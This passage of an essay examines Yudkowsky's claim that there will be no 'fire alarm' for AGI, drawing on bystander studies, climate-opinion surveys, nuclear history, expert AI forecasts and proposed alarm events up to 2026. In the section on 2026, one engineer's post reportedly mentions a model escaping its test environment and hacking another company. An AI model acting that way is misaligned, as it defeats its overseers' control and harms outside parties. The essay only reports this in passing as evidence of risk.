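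PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* noted limits to the camera study. The study's definition of helping was broad enough to include a calming touch, and the cameras covered nightlife districts, where drink may have made some bystanders bolder. The evidence on danger is mixed. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers research with such footage, cites a finding that bystanders' willingness to step in did not depend on how dangerous the incident was. Street fights may all be so obvious that extra danger doesn't make bystanders more likely to step in. If so, the important difference between the smoke and the other cases is how easy they are to recognise, not how much harm they threaten.

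Bystanders usually act, but this doesn't mean that AI developers will, because one person can break up a fight, while a pause may need every developer to join.

### Misjudged majorities in surveys

Surveys give better evidence of pluralistic ignorance than the smoke-room experiment, because researchers can compare what people think with what they believe others think. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to guess what share of the public supported each of four climate policies. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, but the average guesses were between 37% and 43%. The largest gap was for building renewable energy plants on public land, where support was 80% and the average guess was 43%. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low.

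People around the world also underestimate how willing others are to help fight global warming. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to the cause. On average, respondents guessed that 43% of their compatriots would. Those who guessed higher were more willing to contribute themselves.

Policymakers are no better informed. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, asked 191 people at the assembly's 2024 meeting the same question, and their average guess was 37%. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, surveyed German politicians and received 1,599 responses. Respondents from all parties underestimated how willing the public was to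 accept climate taxes and laws. If policymakers misjudge public opinion about AI in the same way, governments may expect voters to object to precautions that voters want.

Newer research complicates this picture. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their income to the conservation charity WWF, and the average guess of that share was 34%. But only 4% gave the money when they had the chance, while participants guessed that 23% had. People tended to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, whatever the question.

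People's general difficulty with estimating percentages therefore explains part of what looks like pluralistic ignorance, but probably not all of it. A bias towards the middle would pull guesses about a two-thirds majority down towards 50%, but the Americans in the study by Sparkman and colleagues guessed well below 50%.

Correcting the mistake has had disappointing results. When Tiede's team told participants that 68% of people were willing to give, more of them said they would too, but Milligan reports no obvious effect on what they gave. The Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* describes a study of more than 3,500 people in 11 countries by Sandra Geiger and colleagues. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, by 7.5 to 20.8 percentage points. Telling them the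 true figure made them little more likely to adopt greener habits, support climate policies or speak out.

These studies count against the hope that people will act once they learn that others agree with them. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's idea about common knowledge, because each participant read the figure privately and had no reason to think that everyone else had read it too. When a fire bell rings, people know that everyone around them hears it. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in Tiede's work, told Milligan she thought people might have to experience for themselves that concern is widespread, and that visible actions such as protesting might influence them more than private donations.

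### Whether fire bells create common knowledge

Grace collected cases in which people stayed put after a fire alarm rang, contrary to Yudkowsky's assumption that they would leave. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing. The lone participant jumped up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and many grew more nervous as they waited. She also found a month's worth of Twitter posts about people ignoring alarms in places such as an airport and a hospital.

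Grace's most serious case is a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals, and other people had to drag some of them out. Grace was not sure that a reluctance to behave oddly explains the deaths, because the alarm may have come too late. The cases show that a fire bell doesn't reliably get a group to leave, but they don't show how often it fails to. The actors in the rerun were ignoring the bell on purpose, and some of the people on Twitter had probably learned from drills and false alarms that a bell meant very little.

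She then asks what a fire alarm could make common knowledge. Yudkowsky said "that there is a fire", but this cannot be right if, as he also said, there hardly ever is one. The alarm might make it common knowledge that it is ringing, but everyone would still have to decide how seriously to take it. It cannot create common knowledge of a 1% chance of fire, for example, because nobody knows what chance an alarm implies. If it is common knowledge that leaving is not embarrassing, something other than the alarm must have made that so.

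The most promising explanation is that the bell means "leave now". People would then not have to judge how likely a fire is, or how much risk justifies going outside, a judgment that might make them look timid. Grace doubts even this. If an alarm went off in her own house without any smoke, she would expect to look silly standing in the street, and she would expect few people to join her. She adds that once people know that bells sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, nobody can be certain that this one has made it acceptable.

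That objection applies to common knowledge in the strict sense, but not to common *p*-belief. Suppose standing outside alone is half as bad for a person as leaving with others is good. By the reasoning that applied to the two generals, she needs only a one-third chance that the others will come, so a bell that people obey half the time would be enough. An unreliable signal can empty a building because a false alarm does so little harm, but it could not trigger a decision as expensive as a pause.

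### Other ways a bell can work

Grace guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people to a fire they haven't noticed because they are asleep or in another part of the building. When she looked for stories of alarms saving lives, she found people who had woken in the night or heard an alarm from elsewhere. She found none about a group that had seen smoke but stayed until the alarm rang, though she admitted that few people would enjoy telling that story. She also recalled, without much confidence, that most people who die in fires are awake. An alarm that wakes people would work just as well for someone who lives alone, so that effect doesn't depend on common knowledge.

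A fire alarm can also give someone evidence that doesn't depend on her own judgement. A person who gets up because she smells smoke is asking others to trust her sense of smell, and they may decide she is a worrier. If an alarm is ringing, she can point to it. Grace compares this to a hypochondriac who owns a good pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. Grace thought "have you seen GPT-3 though?" was similarly useful in conversations about AI, because it was better than saying that AI seemed frightening. Such evidence can help one person persuade a friend long before everyone accepts it.

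Authority may explain more of what happens in schools and student residences, where Grace had mostly seen people obey alarms. The students leave because someone in charge has decided that they must and will make a fuss if they don't. The people filmed waiting through an alarm responded at once when someone in a vest told them to go. The official doesn't have to be brave either, because there is a procedure to follow. Someone wrote that procedure before any fire, perhaps years before, when recommending caution did not look like fear.

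An order also settles how much to do. People who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about whether to take a look or jump out of the window, and an instruction to assemble in the car park resolves this. But the authority giving the order can be wrong about the danger. Grace remarks that alarms in student residences are no better than a random person at assessing the danger of burnt toast, though she allows that arbitrary caution might be better than constant neglect.

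When nobody is in charge, a norm can have a similar effect. If leaving at the bell is what considerate people do, a person who leaves does not reveal how frightened she is. Grace notes that this does not explain how the bell came to determine what people are supposed to do. One answer comes from Lewis's account of conventions, in which people follow such a norm because they expect others to know it and follow it. So something close to common knowledge is involved after all, but it is knowledge of the rule, and people had it before the bell rang.

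People can also commit in advance to acting on an alarm. Someone might say that she isn't very worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm sounds. If it does, she can leave for a reason she gave while calm, which makes her look consistent more than afraid. Grace doubts that this is an important part of how real fire alarms work, but she thinks people reason this way about AI, especially if they are afraid of getting used to a danger that grows slowly.

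The noise itself drives people out. Grace once had to leave an Oxford residence so many times in quick succession that she was hardly worried about fire by the end, but she still remembered the sound with horror. When staying is that unpleasant, even the least anxious person wants to leave, so leaving doesn't show that someone is anxious. Whoever installed the siren imposed this burden in advance, much as the author of the procedure did.

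The noise gives people a reason to leave that has nothing to do with fear, and many other reasons would also work. A man whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first smell of smoke can leave to look after her. Grace predicts that free beer in the car park would help too. She advised the host of a crowded party during the Covid pandemic to put the drinks outside, so that guests who were uneasy about the crowd could go out without explaining themselves. Similarly, a developer may find it easier to slow down if it can cite a legal duty or an insurer's demand than if it has to announce that it is afraid of its own model.

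### What survives of Yudkowsky's account

Yudkowsky's account of fire bells is too simple. People leave for several reasons at once, and some of these would work on a person who was alone. But he was right that a bell can move people without being good evidence of fire. Grace explains this better by pointing out that people build fire alarms. She doubts that anyone would run outside so quickly for a natural object that made a noise near smoke and was wrong as often as an alarm is. People respond to the bell because somebody decided beforehand what should set it off, taught them what to do and gave someone the job of making them do it.

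This changes what it means to say that AGI has no fire alarm. Yudkowsky predicted that no event would act as one, which could be true even if people could build one. Grace suggests, half in jest, that piercing alarms should sound from every building when GPT-7 arrives and continue until responsible authorities have checked that it is safe. Sounding the alarms would be easier than getting people to respond to them. At a university, residents who ignore the bell have to deal with the campus police or the fire brigade. Grace wonders whether "no fire alarm for AI" just means that no authority is willing to get angry with people who carry on as usual.

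His account of the smoke is sounder, within limits. Groups can fail to report a danger that most of their members would have reported alone, but mainly when the danger is hard to recognise. Research on bystanders suggests that in an obvious emergency, such as a street fight, the presence of other people matters much less, and somebody nearly always acts. So the experiment supports a pessimistic forecast about AI only if the signs of danger remain as easy to explain away as the smoke was.

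## The argument that every sign of dangerous AI will be disputed

Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to remain open to dispute. His 2017 essay gives five reasons, besides its premise about how fire alarms work.

1. Inventors often believe an invention is decades away only a few years before they make it.
2. The best-informed people in a field set the pace of progress, but most people judge the pace from average knowledge.
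3. Experts judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work is with today's tools, and the tools keep improving.
4. Confident statements about when AGI will arrive mostly rest on no model of how AI will progress.
5. The first impressive things AI does are the ones that turn out to be easiest, so people can explain each of them away.

He concluded that every sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute, so there would be no fire alarm and people should act without one.

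### What Wilbur Wright predicted

Yudkowsky's first historical example is Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction to his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. Wilbur told the story himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* gives the text, in which he confessed he had said "that men would not fly for 50 years" and added that the mistake had put him off prediction ever since.

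The brothers' memories of the remark varied. Wilbur also wrote that he had expected people to fly some day, but not "within our lifetime", and Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. Wilbur was wrong in every version, but he was also very discouraged, and when he said fifty years he may have been complaining more than forecasting. As *Not within a Thousand Years* recounts, their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they considered the season a failure even though they had broken the distance record for gliding. The engineer Octave Chanute, who was in camp, told them that nobody had ever done better.

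Wright also kept making predictions. In January 1908, ten months before the Paris speech, he wrote in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that he still believed anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also recalled that three rival aviation pioneers had wrongly predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

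Experts can err in either direction. Yudkowsky's examples are all of people who expected an invention too late, but in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A few famous surprises can't show how often inventors misjudge, because people remember them for being surprises. A fair test would also count the inventions that experts thought were close but that never came. Errors in both directions still support the view that people will dispute the signs of dangerous AI, but they give no reason to think AGI is nearer than it looks.

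What happened after the Wrights flew supports Yudkowsky better. In May 1908, nearly four and a half years after the first flight, *Scientific American* declared there could be "no further doubt" that they could fly, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. The brothers were partly responsible for the delay, since they stopped flying in 1905 and didn't start again until May 1908. But if people could doubt a working aeroplane for so long, they might also doubt a working AGI, which is the only fire alarm Yudkowsky allowed for.

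### Fermi's ten per cent

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom. If the split releases more neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could power an electricity plant or a bomb. According to Yudkowsky's essay, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

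The ten per cent figure comes from the reminiscences of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, in *The Intellectual Migration*. Early in 1939, Szilard wanted to keep fission research secret from Germany. His colleague Isidor Rabi took the idea to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

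Giving an idea a ten per cent chance is the same as being ninety per cent sure it is wrong, but the essay makes Fermi sound more dogmatic than he was. He was guessing about something nobody had yet measured, and he was already preparing an experiment to measure it. Szilard and a colleague saw the neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's own experiment soon showed them too. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the American government's 1945 report on the bomb project, Fermi told the US Navy that same month that a controlled or explosive chain reaction might be possible, though he warned that the data might not yet support accurate predictions. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in about 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admitted he had no citation.

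The full story still helps Yudkowsky's argument, because it shows that people can hear the same probability and disagree about what to do. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for his co-written 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes both the ten per cent estimate and Rabi's reply. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

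Szilard's own case is better evidence that inventors misjudge how close they are. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, had patented the idea, and had worried about the danger longer than anyone else. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, which was what he had been missing. When Szilard heard about it in January, he saw at once what it might mean and cancelled his letter.

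Other people noticed the sign too. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes a news release of 24 February 1939, more than six years before Hiroshima, whose headline raised the possibility of an explosive chain reaction. But Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all. Weart considers the French view entirely correct for the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. In the summer of 1940 physicists still could not tell whether anyone would ever achieve a chain reaction. Well-informed people disagreed for respectable reasons, even though they had plenty of evidence by then.

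### Average knowledge and today's tools

Fermi's first chain reaction took place at the University of Chicago in December 1942, under wartime secrecy. A physicist elsewhere who wondered how far off nuclear energy was would have relied on his own knowledge, unaware of what Fermi's team had learned. Yudkowsky thought most people who discuss AGI make the same mistake by asking whether they themselves can see how to build it, when what matters is whether the researchers on the leading project can.

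A commenter on the essay agreed that a secret project could be far ahead, but objected that seeing no sign of one is still evidence, though weak, that none exists. Suppose someone puts the chance that a project is within two years of AGI at 10%, and thinks such a project would leave visible traces half the time. If she sees no traces, her estimate should fall to about 5%.

How much outsiders can learn depends on how open the leading groups are. In March 1939, groups in Paris and New York independently found that fission releases neutrons. Both published within weeks of each other, so anyone who read the journals was only slightly behind. By 1942 the work was secret and outsiders were years behind. Yudkowsky's premise is therefore much stronger for a secret project than for an open one. It also implies that some people will know before the rest. If so, the difficulty is getting them to speak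 and others to believe them, and disclosure rules might help with that.

Yudkowsky supported his premise about tools with the example of Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus and who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The essay says he dismissed energy from fission, which nobody discovered until five years later. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that Rutherford limited the remark to the methods and knowledge that physicists then had. He was judging by the tools of the day, as Yudkowsky said, but he acknowledged this, and any listeners who took his remark as a forecast were mistaken.

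Yudkowsky also asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. An expert who finds the work painfully hard today should therefore expect much of it to be easy soon. But this shows only that things already possible get easier, not how many things that are now impossible must become possible before AGI.

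Experts also notice that their tools are improving. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Of these, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% said the opposite. Experts may not have allowed for this properly in their forecasts, but Yudkowsky's main evidence was that he had never seen anyone write down such a correction.

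### Forecasts without a model

Yudkowsky once heard a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One said a robot could not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said AI could not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. AI systems at the time scored between 50 and 60%, and a few months later a new method reached about 70%.

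He took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence wasn't based on a model of progress. He argued that a researcher who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two.

But a panellist could be sure that AGI would not arrive within two years without being able to name the least impressive thing AI would still be unable to do. Similarly, it is easy to be sure that a man who has never run will not finish a marathon next week, but much harder to name the shortest distance he will fail to complete. Still, this reasoning supports only a short forecast, and the panel had spoken of decades.

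Grace and colleagues defend forecasting on different grounds. They note that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over long periods has been strikingly regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and on some measures of AI performance. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend without knowing what the next discovery will be. But nobody knows what level on the trend corresponds to AGI, so people will still argue about what a test score means even if the method predicts it three years in advance.

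### The gap of 77 years

Yudkowsky's best evidence that experts had no model came from the same survey. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A randomly chosen minority instead estimated when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122. (The essay has 44 and 121.)

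Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent had to contradict himself. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Yudkowsky concluded that answers differ like this when people have to estimate something they can't and have a sense of which answer sounds respectable. A question about jobs brings unemployment to mind, and respondents may have thought it respectable to reassure people about it.

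A commenter on the essay offered a less dramatic explanation, and another confirmed the details of the questionnaire. People in the occupations group first gave dates for four jobs. They then named a job they expected machines to take over especially late and gave a date for that, before giving a date for all occupations. Anyone who wanted to be consistent had to give a later date for all occupations than for any of the individual jobs.

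The published figures fit this explanation. One of the four jobs was AI researcher, and the median forecasts for it ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. Someone who has just said that machines will take a century to replace AI researchers can hardly say that they will replace everybody in 45 years. The forecasts are still odd, because doing every task includes AI research, yet one group expected this in 45 years and a similar group put AI research alone at 80 or more. As the commenter said, the respondents had probably not thought about the question for five minutes.

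Later surveys found the gap again with many more respondents, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports.

| 50% chance by | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

A small sample therefore doesn't explain the gap. The gap's persistence doesn't show which explanation is right, because if the question order led respondents to give later dates in 2016, it would do so again in later surveys that kept the same order.

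Other details that should make no difference also changed the answers. People gave later dates when asked how likely AGI was by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given likelihood. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that every forecast varied with the conference the respondent attended. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 50 years AI could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, which is close to the shorter of the two answers in 2016.

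These results support Yudkowsky's view that expert forecasts of AGI are unreliable, but not his prediction that people would remain in the same state of knowledge until very near the end. Between 2022 and 2023, experts' expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 38 years to 24. They evidently saw something that changed their minds, though they may not have agreed on what.

### Why each achievement can be explained away

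Some people once thought that a computer could win the world chess championship only after real progress towards AGI. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using methods that had little use outside chess. Yudkowsky thought that people had learned much more about chess than about AI, because they now knew that a machine could play chess well without being generally intelligent.

He attributed this to a selection effect. People are unsure how much progress each impressive feat requires, and the feats AI achieves first will be the ones whose difficulty they most overestimated. Suppose everyone thinks that each of ten feats requires AI to reach level 50 on some scale of progress, but they actually require levels 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. When AI achieves the first, a naive observer concludes that it has reached level 50. It has only reached level 5, so a sceptic who says that the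 feat was easier than it looked is right.

The sceptic's reply gets weaker each time he repeats it. By the time AI has achieved eight of the ten feats, it has reached at least level 75, which is higher than the naive observer thinks. Although each feat was the easiest one left when AI achieved it, the eight can't all have been easy. The selection effect is therefore a good reason to discount the first few achievements, but not a long run of them.

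The sceptic's one remaining good answer is that AI may have used the same shortcut for all the feats. If everything on the list were a written examination, for example, a system that had memorised a great many examinations could pass them all. It therefore matters how AI achieves a feat, and a sign that is open to dispute can still be much better evidence than the one before it. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, more seriously than Deep Blue because he thought it relied on fairly general techniques.

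### Uncertainty that never changes

Another commenter on the essay described rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected number of further rolls is always twenty, even after a hundred failures or immediately before the roll that succeeds, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. The roller knows in advance that her last estimate will be badly wrong, but she can't prevent this and has made no mistake.

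An expert who says "fifty years" every year until the invention appears could be reasoning correctly each time. If the chance of a decisive discovery is 2% in any year, the average wait is always fifty years, but there is also always about a 4% chance that the discovery will come within two years. An estimate of "fifty years" made two years before an invention is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning, so the stories about Wright and Fermi show less about inventors' judgement than they seem to.

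Yudkowsky's own account of AI progress resembles the die example. He wrote that after each breakthrough, people still won't know how many more they need. If the next breakthrough always had a one-in-five chance of being the last one needed, the expected number remaining would stay at five.

The example undermines his complaint about the experts but strengthens his advice, because there is no point in waiting for an estimate to change if it never will. If someone thinks a 2% annual chance of AGI is enough to justify action, they already have reason to act, while anyone who needs a higher chance will still be waiting when AGI arrives. But the die is a poor model if people can learn how quickly the rolls are coming, or whether the chance of success is rising. Expected dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that AI researchers thought they had learned something like this.

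### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Yudkowsky expected some evidence that AGI was near, comparable to smoke under a door, and denied that "There's no fire alarm for AGI" meant there would be none. But he thought it quite possible that outsiders would see very little before a secret project succeeded. Of his premises, only the one about the best-informed people supports the idea that evidence might be missing, and only for people outside the leading project.

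A more modest claim is that there will be evidence but people will always dispute it. All five premises support this to some degree. If forecasters are unreliable and sceptics often have good reason to discount an achievement, people will go on disagreeing. But the premises don't show that the disagreement will stay as wide as it was in 2017, and dissenters matter much less if they are 5% of the field than if they are half of it.

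Yudkowsky's main claim was that there will be no common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. He derived it from the claim about disputed evidence, writing that the smoke will always be arguable "and so" there will never be a fire alarm. This is the weakest step in the argument, because his own account of fire alarms contradicts it. He had just explained that a fire bell is poor evidence of fire and gets people out anyway. If a bell doesn't need to be good evidence, the lack of undisputed evidence can't rule one out. AGI lacks an agreed signal with an agreed response, but the premises about forecasting don't show that people can't create one.

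History offers some direct support for the claim about acceptability. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists restrict the circulation of dangerous results, and he predicted, in a letter quoted by Weart, that many would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists were cool towards him, partly because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering. Better evidence would have answered that objection, but not their suspicion that he wanted to make money from his patent or their view that secrecy was alien to science.

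The last claim is that people should therefore act now. The lack of an alarm isn't enough to establish this, because it depends on whether there is useful work to do now and whether the benefits of starting early outweigh the drawbacks. If both conditions hold, people should start now even if an alarm is certain to ring later, as in Russell's example of aliens whose arrival date everyone knows. The argument does remove one excuse for waiting, which is that a clear signal will come.

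This is good advice for a researcher deciding whether to study the problem, because she can begin alone, but it is much less helpful to a company deciding whether to pause. In the pause game, a developer that stops without confidence that its rivals will stop too gets the worst result, and telling it not to wait for common knowledge doesn't change that. For such a company, the same premises support building an alarm more strongly than acting without one.

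### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky's law of continued failure is his answer to people who accept all this but would still wait, because they expect governments and companies to respond sensibly once the danger is obvious enough. He argued that an institution able to respond well to a shock would usually have been able to avoid the mistake in the first place. A massive and obvious failure is therefore evidence that the institution can't correct itself, and a shock doesn't give it that ability. He allowed an exception for institutions that already do most things right and fail at only one or two steps.

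His example has turned out partly as he expected. After the Equifax breach of 2017, Congress made it free to freeze credit records, but American lenders kept using Social Security numbers to identify customers.

The physicists of 1939 are a harder case for him. That spring Szilard and his friends proposed withholding fission results from publication, and won the support of Bohr, leading physicists in Britain, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. According to Weart, the French refused, partly because they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to the pact and feared that others would publish first. The head of Columbia's physics department then decided to publish. Szilard recalled that a misunderstanding contributed to that decision. Rabi had concluded that the results were no longer secret because a physicist in Illinois already knew them,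 but the man knew only because Szilard had told him in confidence.

The first attempt at secrecy clearly failed, but a little over a year later physicists were censoring themselves fairly thoroughly. In 1940 they withheld results including the discovery that carbon could be used in a reactor, the prediction that reactors could produce plutonium, and a calculation that a bomb needed only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. Yudkowsky could reply that the physicists fall under his exception, since they had nearly agreed the first time. Germany's invasion of its neighbours had also made the danger much harder to dispute.

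The American government's response improved too. The Navy listened to Fermi in March 1939 but did nothing, and in July it told Szilard that it could hardly support such research. President Roosevelt appointed a committee that October, after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers 2002) describes how the joint project with Britain to build a bomb began only late in 1941, after American physicists learned of a British memorandum on the subject. The government had ignored the danger for most of three years, but it then built the bomb in less than four. However, it was acting on an opportunity to build a weapon, which is different from learning to hold one back.

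American drug regulation is closer to what people hope for from AI policy. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. The law at the time didn't require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and a bill to replace that law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress passed a new law that required companies to show safety first.

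Before the reform, officials already knew what was wrong but had no power to fix it, and the deaths gave Congress a reason to grant that power. Yudkowsky's law assumes that institutions fail because they lack ability. When they fail because they lack authority or a political motive, a shock can supply what is missing, especially if somebody has already drafted the remedy. A few famous reforms don't show how often this happens, just as two surprised inventors don't show how often experts are wrong. It was also clear that the poisoned medicine had killed the patients, and the cause of an early AI accident may be harder to establish.

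## Events proposed as the alarm, from AlphaGo to 2026

In the nine years since Yudkowsky's prediction, somebody has asked after almost every major advance in AI whether it was the alarm. To count as one, an event would have to be public, have a broadly agreed meaning, and make action acceptable. The last condition is harder to meet for a pause than for research.

### From AlphaGo to the 2023 statement

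Yudkowsky raised the first candidate himself in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, asking whether AlphaGo was "smoke under the door, a sign of AGI in 10 years or less". He thought it was some evidence, because its techniques were fairly general. It also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because he would have expected Go to draw on any general human ability that was hard for machines to match. Observing a thousand Earths might show that a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but nobody can do that, and anyone could argue that Go had simply turned out to be easy. The ten years ended in March 2026, with no agreement that AGI had arrived.

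Even readers who shared his worries disagreed about AlphaGo. One commenter had put Go on a list of things that would happen shortly before the end, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won, though much less so than other people they had talked to. Another couldn't remember anyone treating Go as that kind of sign. The match was widely publicized, but people had not agreed beforehand on what a computer's victory would mean.

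OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) impressed people who followed the field, and Grace found it useful to mention in conversation. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let everyone else try a similar system. Yudkowsky had listed what it would take, by their own published accounts, for leading scientists to believe that AGI was close: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their work difficult, or being deeply impressed by how smart their AI seemed, for example in conversation. He thought an AI that met the last condition would already be an AGI. Years later a reader of the essay replied that ChatGPT did seem pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was an AGI or the impression was mistaken. Few researchers thought ChatGPT was an AGI, so either the condition had been a poor one or researchers had changed their minds about it once a machine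 met it.

ChatGPT made the worry easier to voice. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A joint statement helps create common knowledge because each signatory can see who else signed. But the statement did not mention any particular action, so people who would have disagreed about a pause could all sign it, and the companies kept building larger models.

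### The mathematical results of 2026

The online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as a fire alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. No such agreement existed, and the result, like AI's earlier wins at chess and Go, did not serve as an alarm.

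In 2026 AI moved from competition problems to famous open ones. In July somebody using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain systems of equations can be inverted. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it could be verified extremely quickly but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Retraction Watch reported that in October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems.

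These results are harder to dispute than earlier achievements, because a computer can check a proof. The argument over Navier–Stokes was about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denied having seen that work.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the results are a sign of danger, as Yudkowsky predicted. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because the system can test its own answers, and nobody can test a business plan or a peace treaty that way. A theorem also doesn't hurt anyone. On the other hand, a system that finds what generations of specialists missed cannot just be repeating what it has read. People usually discount an AI achievement by saying it was the easiest one left, and that argument gets weaker as the list of achievements grows.

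The Jacobian result did work as an alarm for at least one person. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) is by a software engineer who had first considered pulling a "personal fire alarm" more than three years earlier. By the summer of 2026, the engineer's employer had said to stop writing code by hand, an AI developer had held back a model because of its dangerous abilities, and a model had escaped from its test environment and hacked another company. The engineer also mentioned that the robots at that year's RoboCup football tournament looked ready to play against toddlers. The engineer planned to quadruple some very small donations to AI safety and look into starting a local campaign group, but not to spend any savings yet.

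The engineer posted the decision because there would probably never be a good shared moment for it, and one announcement might prompt others. But when a commenter suggested taking a course in AI safety, another replied that they lacked the credentials for any job it might lead to. That person was already worried and wasn't embarrassed about it. They held back because they didn't know what they could usefully do, and an alarm wouldn't have changed that.

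### Soares's case against warning shots

An AI accident might work as an alarm where an achievement doesn't, because it shows harm as well as skill. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, doubted this in a 2022 essay, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about such dangers to treat the aftermath of the Covid pandemic as a practice run for AI. He reasoned that if warning shots work, a disease that killed millions should have made it possible to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. There was no ban by late 2022, and Soares expected governments to respond no better to an AI accident.

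The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has established that this kind of research caused the pandemic. Many virologists think the virus came from animals, so they don't see Covid as a warning about laboratories. An AI accident would be harder to dismiss if the developer's own records explained it.

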